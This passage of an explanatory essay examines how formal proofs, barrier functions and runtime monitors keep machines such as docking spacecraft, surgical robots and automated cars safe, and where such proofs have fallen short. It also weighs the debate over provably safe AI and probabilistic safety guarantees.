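With a 5-metre error and a 2-second delay, this becomes 45 − 2v − 50v² ≥ 0, and the speed limit falls to about 0.93 metres per second. That assumes the craft coasts during the delay. If its thrusters were still pushing it forward at 0.01 metres per second squared, the limit would be about 0.91 metres per second.

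The same error matters more at close range. At 10 metres, the error and the delay together lower the speed limit by a third, from 0.45 to 0.30 metres per second. At 5 metres, the craft may already be touching the satellite, so no approach speed is safe. A docking craft therefore needs sensors that become more accurate as it gets closer. Wang and colleagues note that poor or outdated observations during satellite capture can require the craft to approach more slowly or find the target again before making contact.

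*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) applies the same rule to a warehouse robot. At 1.2 metres per second, with a quarter-second delay, braking of 1.6 metres per second squared and an extra margin of 0.2 metres, the robot needs 0.95 metres to stop. If something blocks its view so that it can rely on only 0.8 metres of clear floor, the monitor should refuse the command, however confident the policy is. STATE16 is a company run by Or, but anyone can check the arithmetic.

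### From a rule to a barrier function

The left-hand side of the braking rule is a barrier function, a formula that stays at or above zero while the system is safe. Call it h:

h = r − v²/(2a)

Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, give the three conditions that such a function has to meet:

- h is at least zero in every state where the machine may start.
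- h is negative in every unsafe state.
- While h is at least zero, the controller keeps it from falling too fast.

The last condition does most of the work. A common way to write it is

rate of change of h + k × h ≥ 0

where k is a positive number that the designers choose. When h is large, it may fall quickly. As h approaches zero it must fall more and more slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all, so it never becomes negative.

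For the docking craft, if u is how hard it brakes, h changes at a rate of v(u/a − 1). Putting this into the condition gives the least braking that the monitor can accept:

u ≥ a × (1 − k × h/v)

Suppose the craft is closing at 0.8 metres per second and k is 0.05 per second.

| Distance | h | Least braking the monitor accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 18 m | None |
| 40 m | 8 m | 0.005 m/s², half of full braking |
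| 32 m | 0 m | 0.01 m/s², full braking |

If the policy already brakes at least this hard, the monitor does not change the command. Otherwise, the monitor raises the braking to the minimum. The craft therefore slows gradually near the limit, and the policy keeps as much control as the rule allows.

Most machines have no formula as simple as this one. Developers can train a neural network to act as the barrier function, but they must then verify that it meets the conditions. Henzinger and colleagues explain why this verification becomes impractical for complex systems. If a check needs 100 points along each dimension, a system with two variables needs 10,000 points. A spacecraft's position and velocity in three dimensions are six variables, so the check needs a trillion points, and the spacecraft will visit almost none of those states.

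They solve this by checking the barrier function during operation, and only in the region the machine could reach in the next few moments. The warning comes in time if each check finishes before the next sensor reading and looks far enough ahead for an emergency response to work. They tested the method on a satellite rendezvous task. The drawback is that the check may not show that the barrier function is invalid until the approach is under way, so the craft must have a safe way to back out.

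### One override, step by step

A monitor can also switch completely to the backup controller, which is easier to prove safe. Suppose the docking craft's monitor checks the policy's command every 2 seconds and the position error is at most 5 metres.

1. The navigation system reports a distance of 50 metres and a closing speed of 0.92 metres per second. The monitor subtracts the possible error and works with 45 metres.
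2. The policy's command is to coast. After 2 seconds, the craft would be 43.16 metres away in the worst case and would need 42.32 metres to stop. The monitor passes the command on.
3. Two seconds later, the policy's command is to coast again. The craft would end up 41.32 metres away and still need 42.32 metres to stop. The monitor blocks the command while the craft can still stop safely.
4. The backup controller brakes at the full 0.01 metres per second squared. After 2 seconds, the craft is moving at 0.90 metres per second. It is at least 41.34 metres away and needs 40.5 metres to stop.
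5. The monitor tests the policy's next command. It returns control to the policy if the craft could still stop after following that command, and keeps braking if not.

To prove this, assume the craft can stop in time now. If the monitor passes a command on, it has already calculated that the craft will still be able to stop in time at the next check. If it blocks the command, the craft starts braking, which by assumption will stop it in time. Either way, the craft can still stop in time at the next check, and the same argument applies to every check after that. The craft therefore never hits the satellite, whatever commands the policy gives.

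The proof holds only if the satellite stays still, the brakes deliver at least 0.01 metres per second squared of deceleration, the position error never exceeds 5 metres, and the speed reading is correct. A monitor that relied on this proof would have allowed DART's approach if it had used DART's wrong estimates.

A spacecraft that brakes to a halt near a satellite will start to drift again if the two are on slightly different orbits. The backup controller in *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) therefore steers the craft onto an ellipse around the satellite that it can follow without using its engine. The paper compares four monitor designs, which either switch controllers or adjust the command as little as possible. In one of the switching designs, the craft can break several safety limits at once, so the designers have to decide beforehand which limit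 takes precedence.

### A surgical tool and its invisible walls

The surgical proof concerns a robot for operations at the base of the skull. The surgeon and the robot hold the same tool. The robot measures how hard the surgeon pushes and moves the tool accordingly. Before the operation, the surgeon marks out the permitted space with flat virtual walls. In *Certifying the Safe Design of a Virtual Fixture Control Algorithm*, Kouskoulas, Renshaw and colleagues (2013) set out to prove that the robot would keep the tool inside those walls.

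An earlier version of the controller slowed the tool in every direction near a wall, including when the surgeon was pulling it away. To correct this, the robot's designers wrote a new rule that affects only the movement perpendicular to the wall:

new velocity = velocity − (1 − d/D) × (the part of the velocity perpendicular to the wall)

Here d is the distance to the wall and D is the thickness of a slow zone in front of it. Movement is unchanged at the outer edge of the zone, where d equals D, and movement perpendicular to the wall falls to zero at the wall itself, where d is zero.

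The analysis found two flaws. One was that the rule did not account for delay. The robot can take up to 18.2 milliseconds to respond, and a tool moving at 200 millimetres per second travels 3.6 millimetres in that time. The tool could therefore cross a thin slow zone and the wall behind it before the robot reacted.

The other flaw appeared where two walls meet at an acute angle. Suppose a floor and a sloping ceiling meet at 45 degrees, and a tool close to the corner is sliding towards it along the floor. The software checks the floor first and finds no movement into it. It then removes the part of the movement directed into the ceiling. The remaining movement points diagonally downwards, so the tool goes through the floor at half its original speed. The designers had noticed that the rule behaved oddly at acute angles, but did not know whether this mattered in practice.

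Kouskoulas and colleagues had begun with a simpler model that had one wall and a robot that responded instantly. Their proof that this model was safe was correct, but it could not reveal either flaw. When they added the delay, they had to redesign the controller to predict where the tool could go before the next response. They then found the problem at the corners when they added more walls.

The final design multiplies the tool's whole movement by a number between 0 and 1, which can shorten the movement but cannot change its direction. If a movement starts and ends on the safe side of a flat wall, any shortened version of it does too. Shortening a movement because of one wall therefore cannot make the tool cross another.

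They proved that if the tool starts inside the permitted space, it stays there, however the surgeon pushes it. The result holds in three dimensions for any number of flat walls, at any positions and angles. The proof has 156,024 steps, and a laptop took 70 minutes to check it. *Formal Methods for Robotic System Control Software* (Kouskoulas, Platzer and Kazanzides, 2013) explains the method through a simplified version with a single wall.

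The proof covers a mathematical model of the control algorithm, not the program that runs on the robot. The model assumes that the robot always responds within the time limit, knows exactly where the tool is, and turns force into speed at a constant ratio, though the real relationship is more complex. It also assumes that the walls do not move, and whether they are in the right place depends on the surgeon who drew them.

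The robot had no learned component, but the proof treats the surgeon's pushing as unpredictable and does not depend on the surgeon's skill. So a learned policy could in principle replace the surgeon without invalidating the proof, provided it moved the tool only through the same controller.

### A laser that must miss a ring

Abate, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Attitude Control Under Nondeterministic Assumptions*, tested a monitor for a directional keep-out zone, like the cone around the Sun. They used ASTROS, a platform at the Georgia Institute of Technology that turns almost without friction on a cushion of air. Twelve small gas thrusters control its rotation. The platform carried a laser pointer whose beam was never allowed to enter a ring about 18 feet (5.5 metres) away. A person with a joystick tried to steer the beam in.

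Ten times a second, the monitor went through four steps:

1. It read the platform's orientation and rotation, along with the joystick command.
2. It calculated a range of states certain to contain the platform's real state after 0.6 seconds of that command.
3. It calculated where the platform could be at each moment of the next 15 seconds if the backup controller took over.
4. It passed the command on if the beam would miss the ring throughout and the platform would finish in a "home" region, where the researchers had already proved that the backup controller could keep it safe indefinitely. Otherwise it used the backup controller.

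The monitor calculated 156 ranges each time in about one millisecond, which is fast enough to make the design practical. Proving a large home region in advance is difficult because the thrusters are weak, so the researchers proved a small one. The monitor lets the platform leave this region whenever it calculates that the platform can get back.

In about a minute of recorded testing, the beam came close to the ring repeatedly but never entered it. The test supports a stronger result, the proof that the beam will never enter the ring under any joystick command and any disturbance of up to 0.02 newton-metres about each axis. The thrusters can apply 2 newton-metres about one axis and 0.5 about the other two. The proof applies to a model of a rigid rotating body with a known distribution of mass, and the platform must start in a state from which the backup controller can reach the home region.

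A real spacecraft might not fit this model, because flexible solar panels or sloshing fuel would make it behave differently from a rigid body. The monitor also needs to know the platform's orientation, which 12 cameras helped to measure in the laboratory. The test did not include a learned policy, but the monitor would treat a policy's commands just like those from the joystick.

### An agent that stops a nuclear inspection robot

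Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, built a safety monitor for a four-wheeled robot that inspects nuclear waste stores. The robot's navigation software estimates positions and plans routes by probabilistic methods that the researchers could not verify, although it is not a learned policy. The monitor is a separate program added to enforce one requirement: the robot must stop immediately if an obstacle is within 5 centimetres.

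The safety program is an "agent", which stores a list of "beliefs", statements it treats as true, and acts on them by fixed rules. This agent has one rule. When the laser scanner measures a distance under 5 centimetres, the agent gains the belief "too close". It then sends a stop signal and adds the belief "stopped". A second program passes the navigation software's speed commands to the wheels, but after a stop signal it sends zero instead.

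The researchers proved one property of each program:

- Whenever the agent believes it is too close to an obstacle, it eventually believes it has stopped.
- After a stop request, the second program outputs only zero speed. With no stop request, it passes commands on unchanged.

These results are weaker than the original requirement. The proof tool could not express time limits, so the researchers replaced "immediately" with "eventually". The first property also concerns the agent's beliefs rather than the movement of its wheels. The agent adds the belief "stopped" after sending the signal, so the property would hold even if the signal never arrived. The second property partly addresses this problem, but the researchers proved it for a simplified model of the program. Neither proof covers the laser scanner, the messages between the programs or the brakes.

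The braking rule shows why the missing time limit matters. Suppose the robot can brake at 1 metre per second squared and takes a tenth of a second to respond. It can stop within 5 centimetres only if it is moving slower than about 0.23 metres per second. At a normal walking pace it would hit the obstacle, although both proofs would still be correct. A complete proof would need a speed limit, or a stopping distance that grows with speed.

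The researchers also tested the robot in a simulated waste store and in a laboratory, where they moved obstacles into its path. The robot stopped each time it detected one within the threshold. In the simulation, the monitor stepped in so often that the researchers adjusted the navigation software to plan wider routes. The navigation software and the monitor shared a laser scanner and a computer, so one fault could disable both. The researchers intend to separate them.

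### When the boundary is soft tissue

The skull-base proof assumes that the walls stay where the surgeon put them, which is reasonable next to bone. Soft tissue moves as the patient breathes and changes shape when a tool presses on it. The robot therefore has to keep measuring the boundary and leave a margin for movement it has not yet detected. If tissue moves towards a blade at speed w and the robot takes τ seconds to measure and respond, the margin must be at least w × τ. At 10 millimetres per second and a delay of 0.2 seconds, the margin is 2 millimetres, which is almost all of the kidney robot's average clearance on motionless models.

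Barrier functions also need a model of how the system responds to commands. *Safety-Ensured Robotic Control Framework for Cutting Task Automation in Endoscopic Submucosal Dissection* (2025), on a procedure for cutting away diseased gut lining, notes that such a model is hard to derive for a robot touching human tissue. The framework uses a "model-free" barrier function, which limits only the velocity command and relies on the robot's built-in controller to follow it. Engineers then do not have to model the robot's full dynamics, but the software still needs the location of the forbidden tissue.

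*Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* (2025) applies the same kind of barrier function to a learned policy. One layer of software detects situations unlike those in the training data, and the barrier function is a backup in case that layer fails. Once the robot begins a stitch, the barrier function keeps the end of its arm inside an ellipsoid, so that it cannot pull the needle far enough to tear the tissue violently. The arm is guaranteed to stay inside the ellipsoid as long as the velocity controller tracks the corrected command. The guarantee does not cover the tissue, which the arm could still tear from inside the ellipsoid if the patient moves and the ellipsoid does not.

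Another option is to limit the force on the tissue instead of the robot's position. *Safe Autonomous Environmental Contact for Soft Robots using Control Barrier Functions* (2025) does this for a robot arm made of flexible material that touches deformable surroundings. The paper points out that a soft robot can push too hard if its motors drive it too fast or too strongly, although engineers often describe soft robots as inherently safe. The barrier function keeps the arm in positions where the contact force should stay below a limit.

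To convert a force limit into safe positions, engineers must know how stiff the tissue is. Suppose the limit is 2 newtons and they assume that the tissue pushes back with 0.5 newtons per millimetre of indentation. The arm may then press up to 4 millimetres deep. If scarring has made the tissue twice as stiff, the same indentation produces 4 newtons, double the limit, while the value of the barrier function remains in the safe range. A force sensor at the tip would reveal the error, but only after the arm had begun to press.

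## Where have proofs fallen short?

A wrong assumption, like the tissue stiffness in the last example, can lead to harm even when the proof is correct. Software can also fail in a part that nobody tried to prove correct. This happened to NASA's Remote Agent in 1999, two years after a verification team had found the same kind of mistake elsewhere in its code.

### The Remote Agent in flight

The Remote Agent was an AI program that controlled the space probe Deep Space 1 in a May 1999 experiment. It had three parts, none of which was a learned policy. A planner turned the mission's goals into a schedule of tasks, the Executive carried out the schedule by sending commands to the spacecraft's systems, and Livingstone diagnosed faults and suggested ways to recover. Operators or the onboard fault protection could switch off the whole experiment with a single command.

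Havelund, Lowry and colleagues report in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* that the Remote Agent took control on Monday 17 May and had achieved 70% of its objectives by 7 a.m. on Tuesday, when the team realised that the agent had not carried out a command. The Executive had stopped, though the rest of the software and the spacecraft were healthy. Operators collected what data they could and ended the run.

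The team found the fault by late that afternoon. They wrote a correction, but the mission's managers decided not to send it because they considered it insufficiently tested and thought the fault very unlikely to recur. On Friday the Remote Agent completed the remaining 30% of its objectives in a six-hour run, with the fault still in place.

### Two tasks that waited for each other

The Executive ran many tasks at once by switching between them. A task with nothing to do slept until another task signalled an event. Each event had a counter that went up by one with every signal, so a task could check whether it had missed a signal while it was busy. If the counter had not changed since its last check, the task went to sleep.

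The check and the sleep were separate steps, and the Executive could switch tasks between them. In flight, that led to the following sequence:

1. Task A checked the counter. It had not changed, so task A was about to go to sleep.
2. The Executive switched to task B, which signalled the event. The counter went up, but the signal woke nobody because task A was still awake.
3. The Executive switched back to task A, which had already made its check. It went to sleep.
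4. Task B waited for a signal from task A, which could not send one until task B woke it.

Neither task could continue, a condition called deadlock. The fix is to make the check and the sleep a single step that the Executive cannot interrupt.

The error had not appeared in more than 300 hours of system-level testing, because it occurred only if the system switched tasks at exactly the wrong moment, and the testers did not control when switches happened. Each test run also tries one order of steps, and two tasks of just ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways.

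### The warning from 1997

In April and May 1997, Havelund's group at NASA used a model checker called SPIN on part of the Executive. A model checker explores every order in which the tasks in a model can run. The group reduced about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model and checked two properties. One was that the Executive would stop any task that relied on a condition that no longer held. For example, it should stop a task that needs the camera on if the camera switches off.

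SPIN found five errors, four of them timing errors. One was in a program that slept until something changed on the spacecraft and then looked for broken conditions. If a condition broke after the program had checked for new events but before it went to sleep, it missed the signal and slept anyway. The group recommended the same fix that would have prevented the deadlock in flight.

The flaw survived for two reasons. In 1997 the group aimed to evaluate the method, so it had neither the task nor the resources to check the whole Executive. Programmers also wrote the faulty code after the check ended, and nobody ran a new check on it.

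After the failure, the group tested whether their tools could have caught it. They received the code on a Friday without being told where the error was. Some of them read it and passed about 700 suspicious lines to colleagues, who built a model and found the deadlock by Sunday. Members of both teams recognised the pattern from 1997, which made the test less independent. The 1997 result is stronger evidence for the method because SPIN found that error with no failure to guide the search.

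No proof covered the code that failed, so the case is a poor argument against formal verification. It supports checking more of the software and repeating the check whenever the code changes. But wider use would have taken a lot of work. Building the 1997 model took about 12 person-weeks, whereas each SPIN run took at most 20 seconds. The group also simplified the code by hand without proving that the model kept every error, so finding no errors in the model would not have shown that the program had none.

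### A correct proof with a false speed

A deadlock occurs entirely inside a program, so a model checker can find it without data on the spacecraft's position. A proof about motion, such as one about the braking rule for docking, also depends on measurements.

Suppose a spacecraft is 50 metres from a satellite and can brake at 0.01 metres per second squared. Its navigation software reports a closing speed of 0.93 metres per second, but the true speed is 1.3.

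| | Reported speed | True speed |
|---|---|---|
| Closing speed | 0.93 m/s | 1.3 m/s |
| Distance needed to stop, v²/(2a) | 43.2 m | 84.5 m |
| Barrier function, 50 m minus that distance | 6.8 m | −34.5 m |

The monitor's result is positive, so it treats the craft as safe, but even if the craft brakes fully from this moment, it will hit the satellite 47 seconds later at 0.83 metres per second. Every step of the proof is still correct, but the proof applies only if the speed reading is right. In such a case, which Or calls a "silent failure", the system keeps operating confidently on a false estimate. A barrier function, Or notes, does not itself establish whether its inputs are valid.

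The error in this example is 0.37 metres per second, and DART's receiver was wrong by about 0.6. Engineers could account for an error of that size in the proof by having the monitor add 0.6 to every speed reading. With the 5-metre position error and 2-second delay used earlier, the highest permitted reading at 50 metres would fall from 0.93 to 0.33 metres per second. The craft would be safe but much slower, and the engineers would have to know the largest possible error.

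The software could also compare the reported speed with the change in distance. The true distance shrinks by 0.37 metres more each second than the reported speed implies. If each distance reading can be wrong by 5 metres in either direction, the measured change between two readings can be wrong by 10 metres even when the reported speed is correct. The software therefore needs 27 seconds to detect the fault with certainty, during which the craft travels 35 metres. The check would have to start about 120 metres away to leave the 84.5 metres needed for braking.

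### Barrier functions in freeway traffic

Cars provide some of the best evidence on how a barrier function performs outside the laboratory. In *Experimental testing of a control barrier function on an automated vehicle*, Gunter, Nice and colleagues describe tests on a Toyota RAV4 in Nashville traffic between December 2021 and January 2022. The car was supposed to stay at least two seconds behind the vehicle in front, so the barrier function was

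h = s − 2v

where s is the gap in metres and v is the car's speed. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), h is zero when the gap is 60 metres. The researchers let h fall by at most a tenth of its value per second, which limits the car's acceleration to

acceleration ≤ (speed of the car in front − v)/2 + 0.05 × h

They paired this limit with a cruise control that ignored the car in front and would have driven into slower traffic. The barrier function alone therefore had to keep the car at a distance, with a trained driver ready to take over.

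In 1.9 hours of data, the cruise control's barrier function kept the car from hitting anything, but the car did not always keep the two-second gap. In 55 of the 106 recorded episodes, the gap was too short from the start, typically because another driver had cut in. The car recovered the gap each time, but the proof does not cover these cases because it assumes a safe starting gap. The gap also became too short in episodes that began safely, which is a more serious problem for the proof. The worst shortfall was 8.7 metres, and the shortest gap in time was 1.17 seconds.

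In *Can control barrier functions keep automated vehicles safe in live freeway traffic?* (2025), Gunter, Nice and colleagues analysed another 1.17 hours of driving in congested freeway traffic, again with a barrier function based on a time gap. When the car started with a safe gap, it later fell short of the required distance by up to 3.4 metres, though 90% of the shortfalls were under 2 metres. When other cars merged in and left it more than 5 metres short, it was moving back towards a safe gap over 98% of the time. The smallest gap was 11.7 metres, and the car never came close to a collision.

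The assumption that most likely failed was that the car accelerates or brakes as soon as it receives a command. Link Lab's *George Gunter*, a summary of the lead researcher's work, reports that the barrier function relied on this assumption and that a model with a lag fitted the data better. The 2025 study, however, offers modelling errors only as a hypothesis for why the car braked less than the barrier function required.

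A lag in braking can leave the car too close to the vehicle ahead. Suppose the car is exactly two seconds behind a vehicle that is 4 metres per second slower, so the formula requires braking at 2 metres per second squared. If the brakes respond immediately, the gap starts to shrink at 4 metres per second, but the required gap shrinks just as fast because the car is slowing down. If they respond a second late, the gap shrinks by 4 metres while the required gap stays the same, so the car ends up 4 metres too close.

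Including the lag makes the physical model more accurate, but it can also make the proof more dependent on uncertain measurements. The new barrier function depends on how hard the other vehicles are accelerating, which the car can only estimate from its sensors.

The barrier function made the car much safer than the cruise control alone, even though the car did not maintain the guaranteed gap. But 1.17 hours without a collision is weak evidence about rare accidents, because with 95% confidence it rules out only rates above about 2.6 collisions per hour.

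### Four gaps between a proof and a machine

The failures in surgery, space and rescue show four ways in which a machine can do harm despite a correct proof.

| Gap | Example | What can reveal or reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong requirement | Schiaparelli's software had to accept radar readings even while they conflicted with the motion sensor, and it did | Review of the requirement and simulation of the whole mission |
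| Wrong physical model | The first model of the skull-base robot responded instantly, but the real robot can take 18.2 milliseconds | Measurements on the real machine |
| Wrong sensor estimate | DART's software calculated that the craft was retreating while it was approaching its target | An independent sensor |
| Unproved code or hardware | The Remote Agent's Executive deadlocked, and water short-circuited the robot in the Pike River mine | More proofs for the code, and tests and spares for the hardware |

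More proof can close a gap completely only when the gap is unverified code. A proof takes the requirement as given, so it cannot show that the requirement is wrong. Engineers can account for an uncertain model or sensor by assuming a wider range of errors in the proof, but this makes the machine slower or less useful. Water got into the Pike River robot's electronics, and no proof about its software would have prevented that.

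The categories overlap. The Schiaparelli lander had a poor requirement, an incomplete parachute model and a wrong estimate of its orientation. Otter's fault protection left its radio off, but public accounts do not make clear whether the designers specified the wrong response or the software failed to follow a correct one.

### The case for provable safety

Some researchers want proofs to cover far more than a safe distance. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues that mathematical proof is the only way to guarantee control over artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most things people can. An AI cannot prove something false, however intelligent it becomes, and simple, reliable hardware can check a proof with little computation. People could therefore require a proof of safety even from an AI whose workings they do not understand.

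The proposal extends to physical machines. Secure hardware in a drone or robot would check that an action complies with a formal specification before allowing it. People would write the specification with help from AI, and AI would produce most of the code and proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro expect the final programs to be mostly ordinary code, because large neural networks look too messy to verify. For a surgical robot like SRT-H, this would mean either converting what its network has learned into ordinary code or having the network supply a proof for each movement.

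*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a related family of approaches that combine a mathematical model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks the AI against both. The docking proof is a small example. Its world model is the equation for braking, its specification is that the craft never touches the satellite, and its verification is the argument that the craft can always stop in time.

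### Can anyone model the physical world well enough?

Tegmark and Omohundro's most contested claim is that engineers can model physical and even social systems precisely. Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that any proof will concern only "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. Even a good model would need detailed measurements of the starting conditions. Dickson gives the example of the system that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars. Verification covered the program's internal logic, but not the landing itself or the possibility of a short circuit in the computer.

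Proofs that depend on biology are especially hard. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that some proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since researchers do not know what much of human RNA does. That is a strong objection to a proof that a patient will not be harmed. It is a weaker objection to the skull-base proof, which requires no biology beyond the position of the walls but establishes much less.

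Nora Ammann, who worked on the guaranteed-safe approach with Dalrymple, answers these critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Ammann accepts that every guarantee is about a model, but argues that a model can be sound without being exact. For example, a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is sound if that is true, even though it does not predict the exact temperature. The docking proof works this way, because it needs only a lower limit on braking and an upper limit on position error.

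Such limits are useful only if they can be narrow enough for the task. If the position error stayed at 5 metres throughout the approach, the model would be sound but the craft could never dock. For simple machines, useful limits are possible. The laser in the ASTROS test stayed out of its ring under a proof with explicit limits on disturbance. A comment under Ammann's post is therefore too sweeping when it dismisses as "risible" the idea that sound models of this kind could be feasible without becoming too vague to use. But for a robot cutting soft tissue, nobody has shown limits that are both reliable and narrow enough for a whole operation.

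Ammann also recommends a runtime monitor that compares the model's predictions with sensor measurements and switches to a more cautious controller if they disagree. Because the guarantee is conditional, checking its conditions during operation is reasonable. The objection in the same comment, that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee, is fairer as a complaint about the word "guarantee", which can suggest that nothing remains to be checked. A monitor also needs reliable measurements and enough time, and DART had neither.

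### The value of stating assumptions

Finally, Ammann argues that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a formal proof at least makes them explicit. The freeway tests support this. The barrier function relied on a written model of how the car responds, so the researchers could compare that model with the recorded data, identify the missing lag and fit a better model. If a learned driving policy had kept too short a gap, they might have had no such equation to inspect.

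The skull-base robot benefited even earlier, because the researchers found two design flaws while making their model more realistic. But written assumptions still have to be tested. DART's requirements covered its receiver's speed error, but the team did not properly test whether the craft still met them after a late change.

*Safeguarded AI*, from the UK research agency ARIA, describes the agency's £59 million programme to find out what such methods can achieve. Ammann now directs the programme, with Dalrymple as technical adviser. ARIA planned to demonstrate AI with quantitative safety guarantees in physical applications, but it has cancelled its second call for such projects and made cybersecurity the main focus of the demonstrations. Projects from the first phase will still run to completion.

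ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the urgent need for secure software. It does not say that proofs about physical systems had failed, so the decision does not settle the dispute with Dickson. The decision also means fewer new trials that could settle it. In its current funding call, ARIA asks for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs and requires applicants to state the threats and assumptions that those proofs cover.

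## Can proving a low failure rate replace proving that failure is impossible?

Nobody has shown how to prove that a whole soft-tissue operation is safe, and He and colleagues accept that no such proof will cover every failure. They propose proving instead that failures are rare enough, a goal they call provable probabilistic safety, and compare this approach with two existing ones.

| Approach | What engineers must show | In symbols |
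|---|---|---|
| Empirical evaluation | The machine seldom fails in a sample of n simulated scenarios | (1/n) × Σ f(xᵢ) is small |
| Provable deterministic safety | The machine does not fail in any possible scenario | f(x) = 0 for every x |
| Provable probabilistic safety | The residual risk is below a threshold θ | E[f(x)] < θ |

As before, f(x) is 1 if scenario x ends unsafely and 0 otherwise. The average E depends on how likely each scenario is, which He and colleagues write as P(x; φ, π), where φ is the machine's behavior and π is the behavior of its surroundings.

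The deterministic approach fails if there is even one scenario that nobody can prove safe. Empirical evaluation is practical, but a low failure rate in a simulator guarantees nothing about the real machine. The probabilistic approach requires a guarantee that the real failure rate is below a threshold, θ, so it tolerates some failures. How reassuring that guarantee is depends on θ. With θ = 0.003, a surgical robot could pass while almost 300 of every 100,000 operations ended unsafely, which is more than three times the reported rate of injuries and deaths for surgeon-controlled robots up to 2013.

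### Explicit models and direct statistics

He and colleagues describe two existing ways to bound the residual risk. One uses an explicit model of the machine and its surroundings, such as a diagram of states joined by transitions with known probabilities. In surgery, the state "clip placed" might lead to "clip secure" 99.9% of the time and to "clip slipped" the other 0.1%. Software follows many random paths through the diagram and counts how many end in failure.

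Proving a low failure rate has worked for simple systems, but it requires a probability for every transition in the model. Where the surroundings are too complicated for engineers to supply these probabilities, they can widen the model until it is sure to cover every rare case. The wider model also includes many dangers that could never occur, which makes the proven limit on the risk too high to be useful.

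The other way needs only a simulator that produces realistic scenarios. One such method gives the zero-failure bound used earlier for test trials.

Extreme value theory, another statistical method, uses near misses to estimate the probability of failure. Traffic researchers measure the time between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there, and a value below zero means a crash. They fit a curve to the smallest values and use it to estimate the probability of a crash. For a surgical robot, the equivalent measurement might be the blade's closest distance to an artery in each operation. The method can use data from operations in which nothing went wrong, but He and colleagues warn that its assumptions may not hold in most practical cases.

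### Prove the ordinary cases and measure the rest

He and colleagues prefer direct statistics, combined with a proof where one is possible. Engineers choose a set of scenarios, Ω, that formal methods can handle, and show two things:

f(x) = 0 for every x in Ω

E[f(x)], counting only scenarios outside Ω, < θ

For a surgical robot, Ω might contain every operation in which the scan is accurate, the tissue moves slower than 10 millimetres per second and the joints respond on time. A barrier function could keep the blade away from the artery in all of these operations. Operations outside Ω, such as those on scarred tissue, would need statistical evidence of a low failure rate.

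Whether an operation falls within Ω depends on hidden faults in the robot as well as on how easy the patient is to operate on. If a joint sticks during a routine operation, the proof's assumptions fail and that operation falls outside Ω, although nobody could have known this beforehand. The simulator must therefore produce hidden faults as often as they really occur.

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that already combines proof and testing in this way. One of its two case studies is a simplified emergency braking system for a car, with three sensors that measure the distance to the vehicle ahead. The radar's accuracy is guaranteed if that vehicle is wide enough, and the laser's is guaranteed if there is no rain or snow. The third sensor, a camera with a learned component, has no guarantee. The software uses the median of the three readings.

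If the radar and the laser are both within half a metre of the true distance, the median of the three readings must be too, however wrong the camera is, because the median always equals one of those two readings or lies between them. Vin and colleagues could therefore prove that the distance estimate is accurate in clear weather behind a wide vehicle, and use all their sensor simulations for other conditions. For the same computing time, this gave a stronger guarantee than testing the whole system at once. Their second case study, on a drone, had the same result.

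The braking proof assumes that the manufacturers' guarantees are true. The statistical part of *ScenicProver* concerns simulated traffic, and its bound does not account for differences between the simulator and the road.

### Theorem 1 and its three errors

He and colleagues do make that allowance. Their Theorem 1 gives a condition that is enough to show that the residual risk outside Ω is below θ:

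measured failure rate + sampling error + machine-model error + environment-model error < θ

- The sampling error is the difference between the failure rate in the runs and the rate that endless runs of the same simulator would give.
- The machine-model error is the change in the failure rate when the real machine replaces the simulated one, for example because its motors respond more slowly.
- The environment-model error is the change when real surroundings replace the simulated ones, for example because more patients have scarred tissue.

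The theorem holds for any machine because the true rate equals the measured rate plus these three differences, some of which may be negative. Treating all three as positive can't lower the total, so if that total is below θ, the true rate is too. However, the theorem doesn't give values for the errors.

Suppose a surgical robot has θ = 0.003. For simplicity, assume that engineers have proved nothing about it, so Ω is empty, and that they have somehow limited each model error to 0.001.

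| | 2,000 simulated operations | 20,000 simulated operations |
|---|---|---|
| Measured failure rate | 0 | 0 |
| Sampling error, at 95% confidence | 0.0015 | 0.00015 |
| Machine-model error | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Environment-model error | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Total | 0.0035 | 0.00215 |
| Below 0.003? | No | Yes |

To pass, the robot must complete slightly more than 3,000 simulated operations without a failure. With 20,000 operations, it could fail in as many as 12 and still pass. But if each of the two model errors could be as large as 0.0015, together they would use up the whole allowance, and no number of simulations would be enough.

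If engineers know each of the three error limits with 95% confidence, they can be only 85% confident that all three hold at once. To be 95% confident in all three, they need about 98.3% confidence in each. For the sampling error, this raises the limit only from 0.00015 to 0.0002 with 20,000 runs. Greater confidence in the limits on the model errors requires more evidence about real operations, which is much harder to get.

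### What the proven region saves

Suppose engineers prove the robot safe in 90% of operations and simulate only the other 10%. If 2,000 simulations of those harder operations produce no failure, the failure rate among them is below 0.0015. They make up a tenth of all operations, so they add at most 0.00015 to the overall rate. Without the proof, engineers would need 20,000 simulations instead of 2,000 to establish the same limit.

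In the supplement to their paper, He and colleagues show that the split reduces the sampling error but leaves the two model errors unchanged. Operations in Ω never end unsafely, either in the simulator or in reality, so they never contributed to the model errors.

A proof may still make those errors easier to limit, since engineers have fewer kinds of operation to model. But it is only certain to reduce the number of simulated runs needed, and those runs are the easiest evidence to collect.

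### Can anyone limit the model errors?

For the invented robot, measuring the model error by comparing simulated failures with real ones would take more real operations than testing the robot directly. Showing that the real failure rate is within 0.001 of a simulated rate near zero would take about 3,000 real operations without a failure. About 1,000 such operations would show, without a simulator, that the rate is below 0.003.

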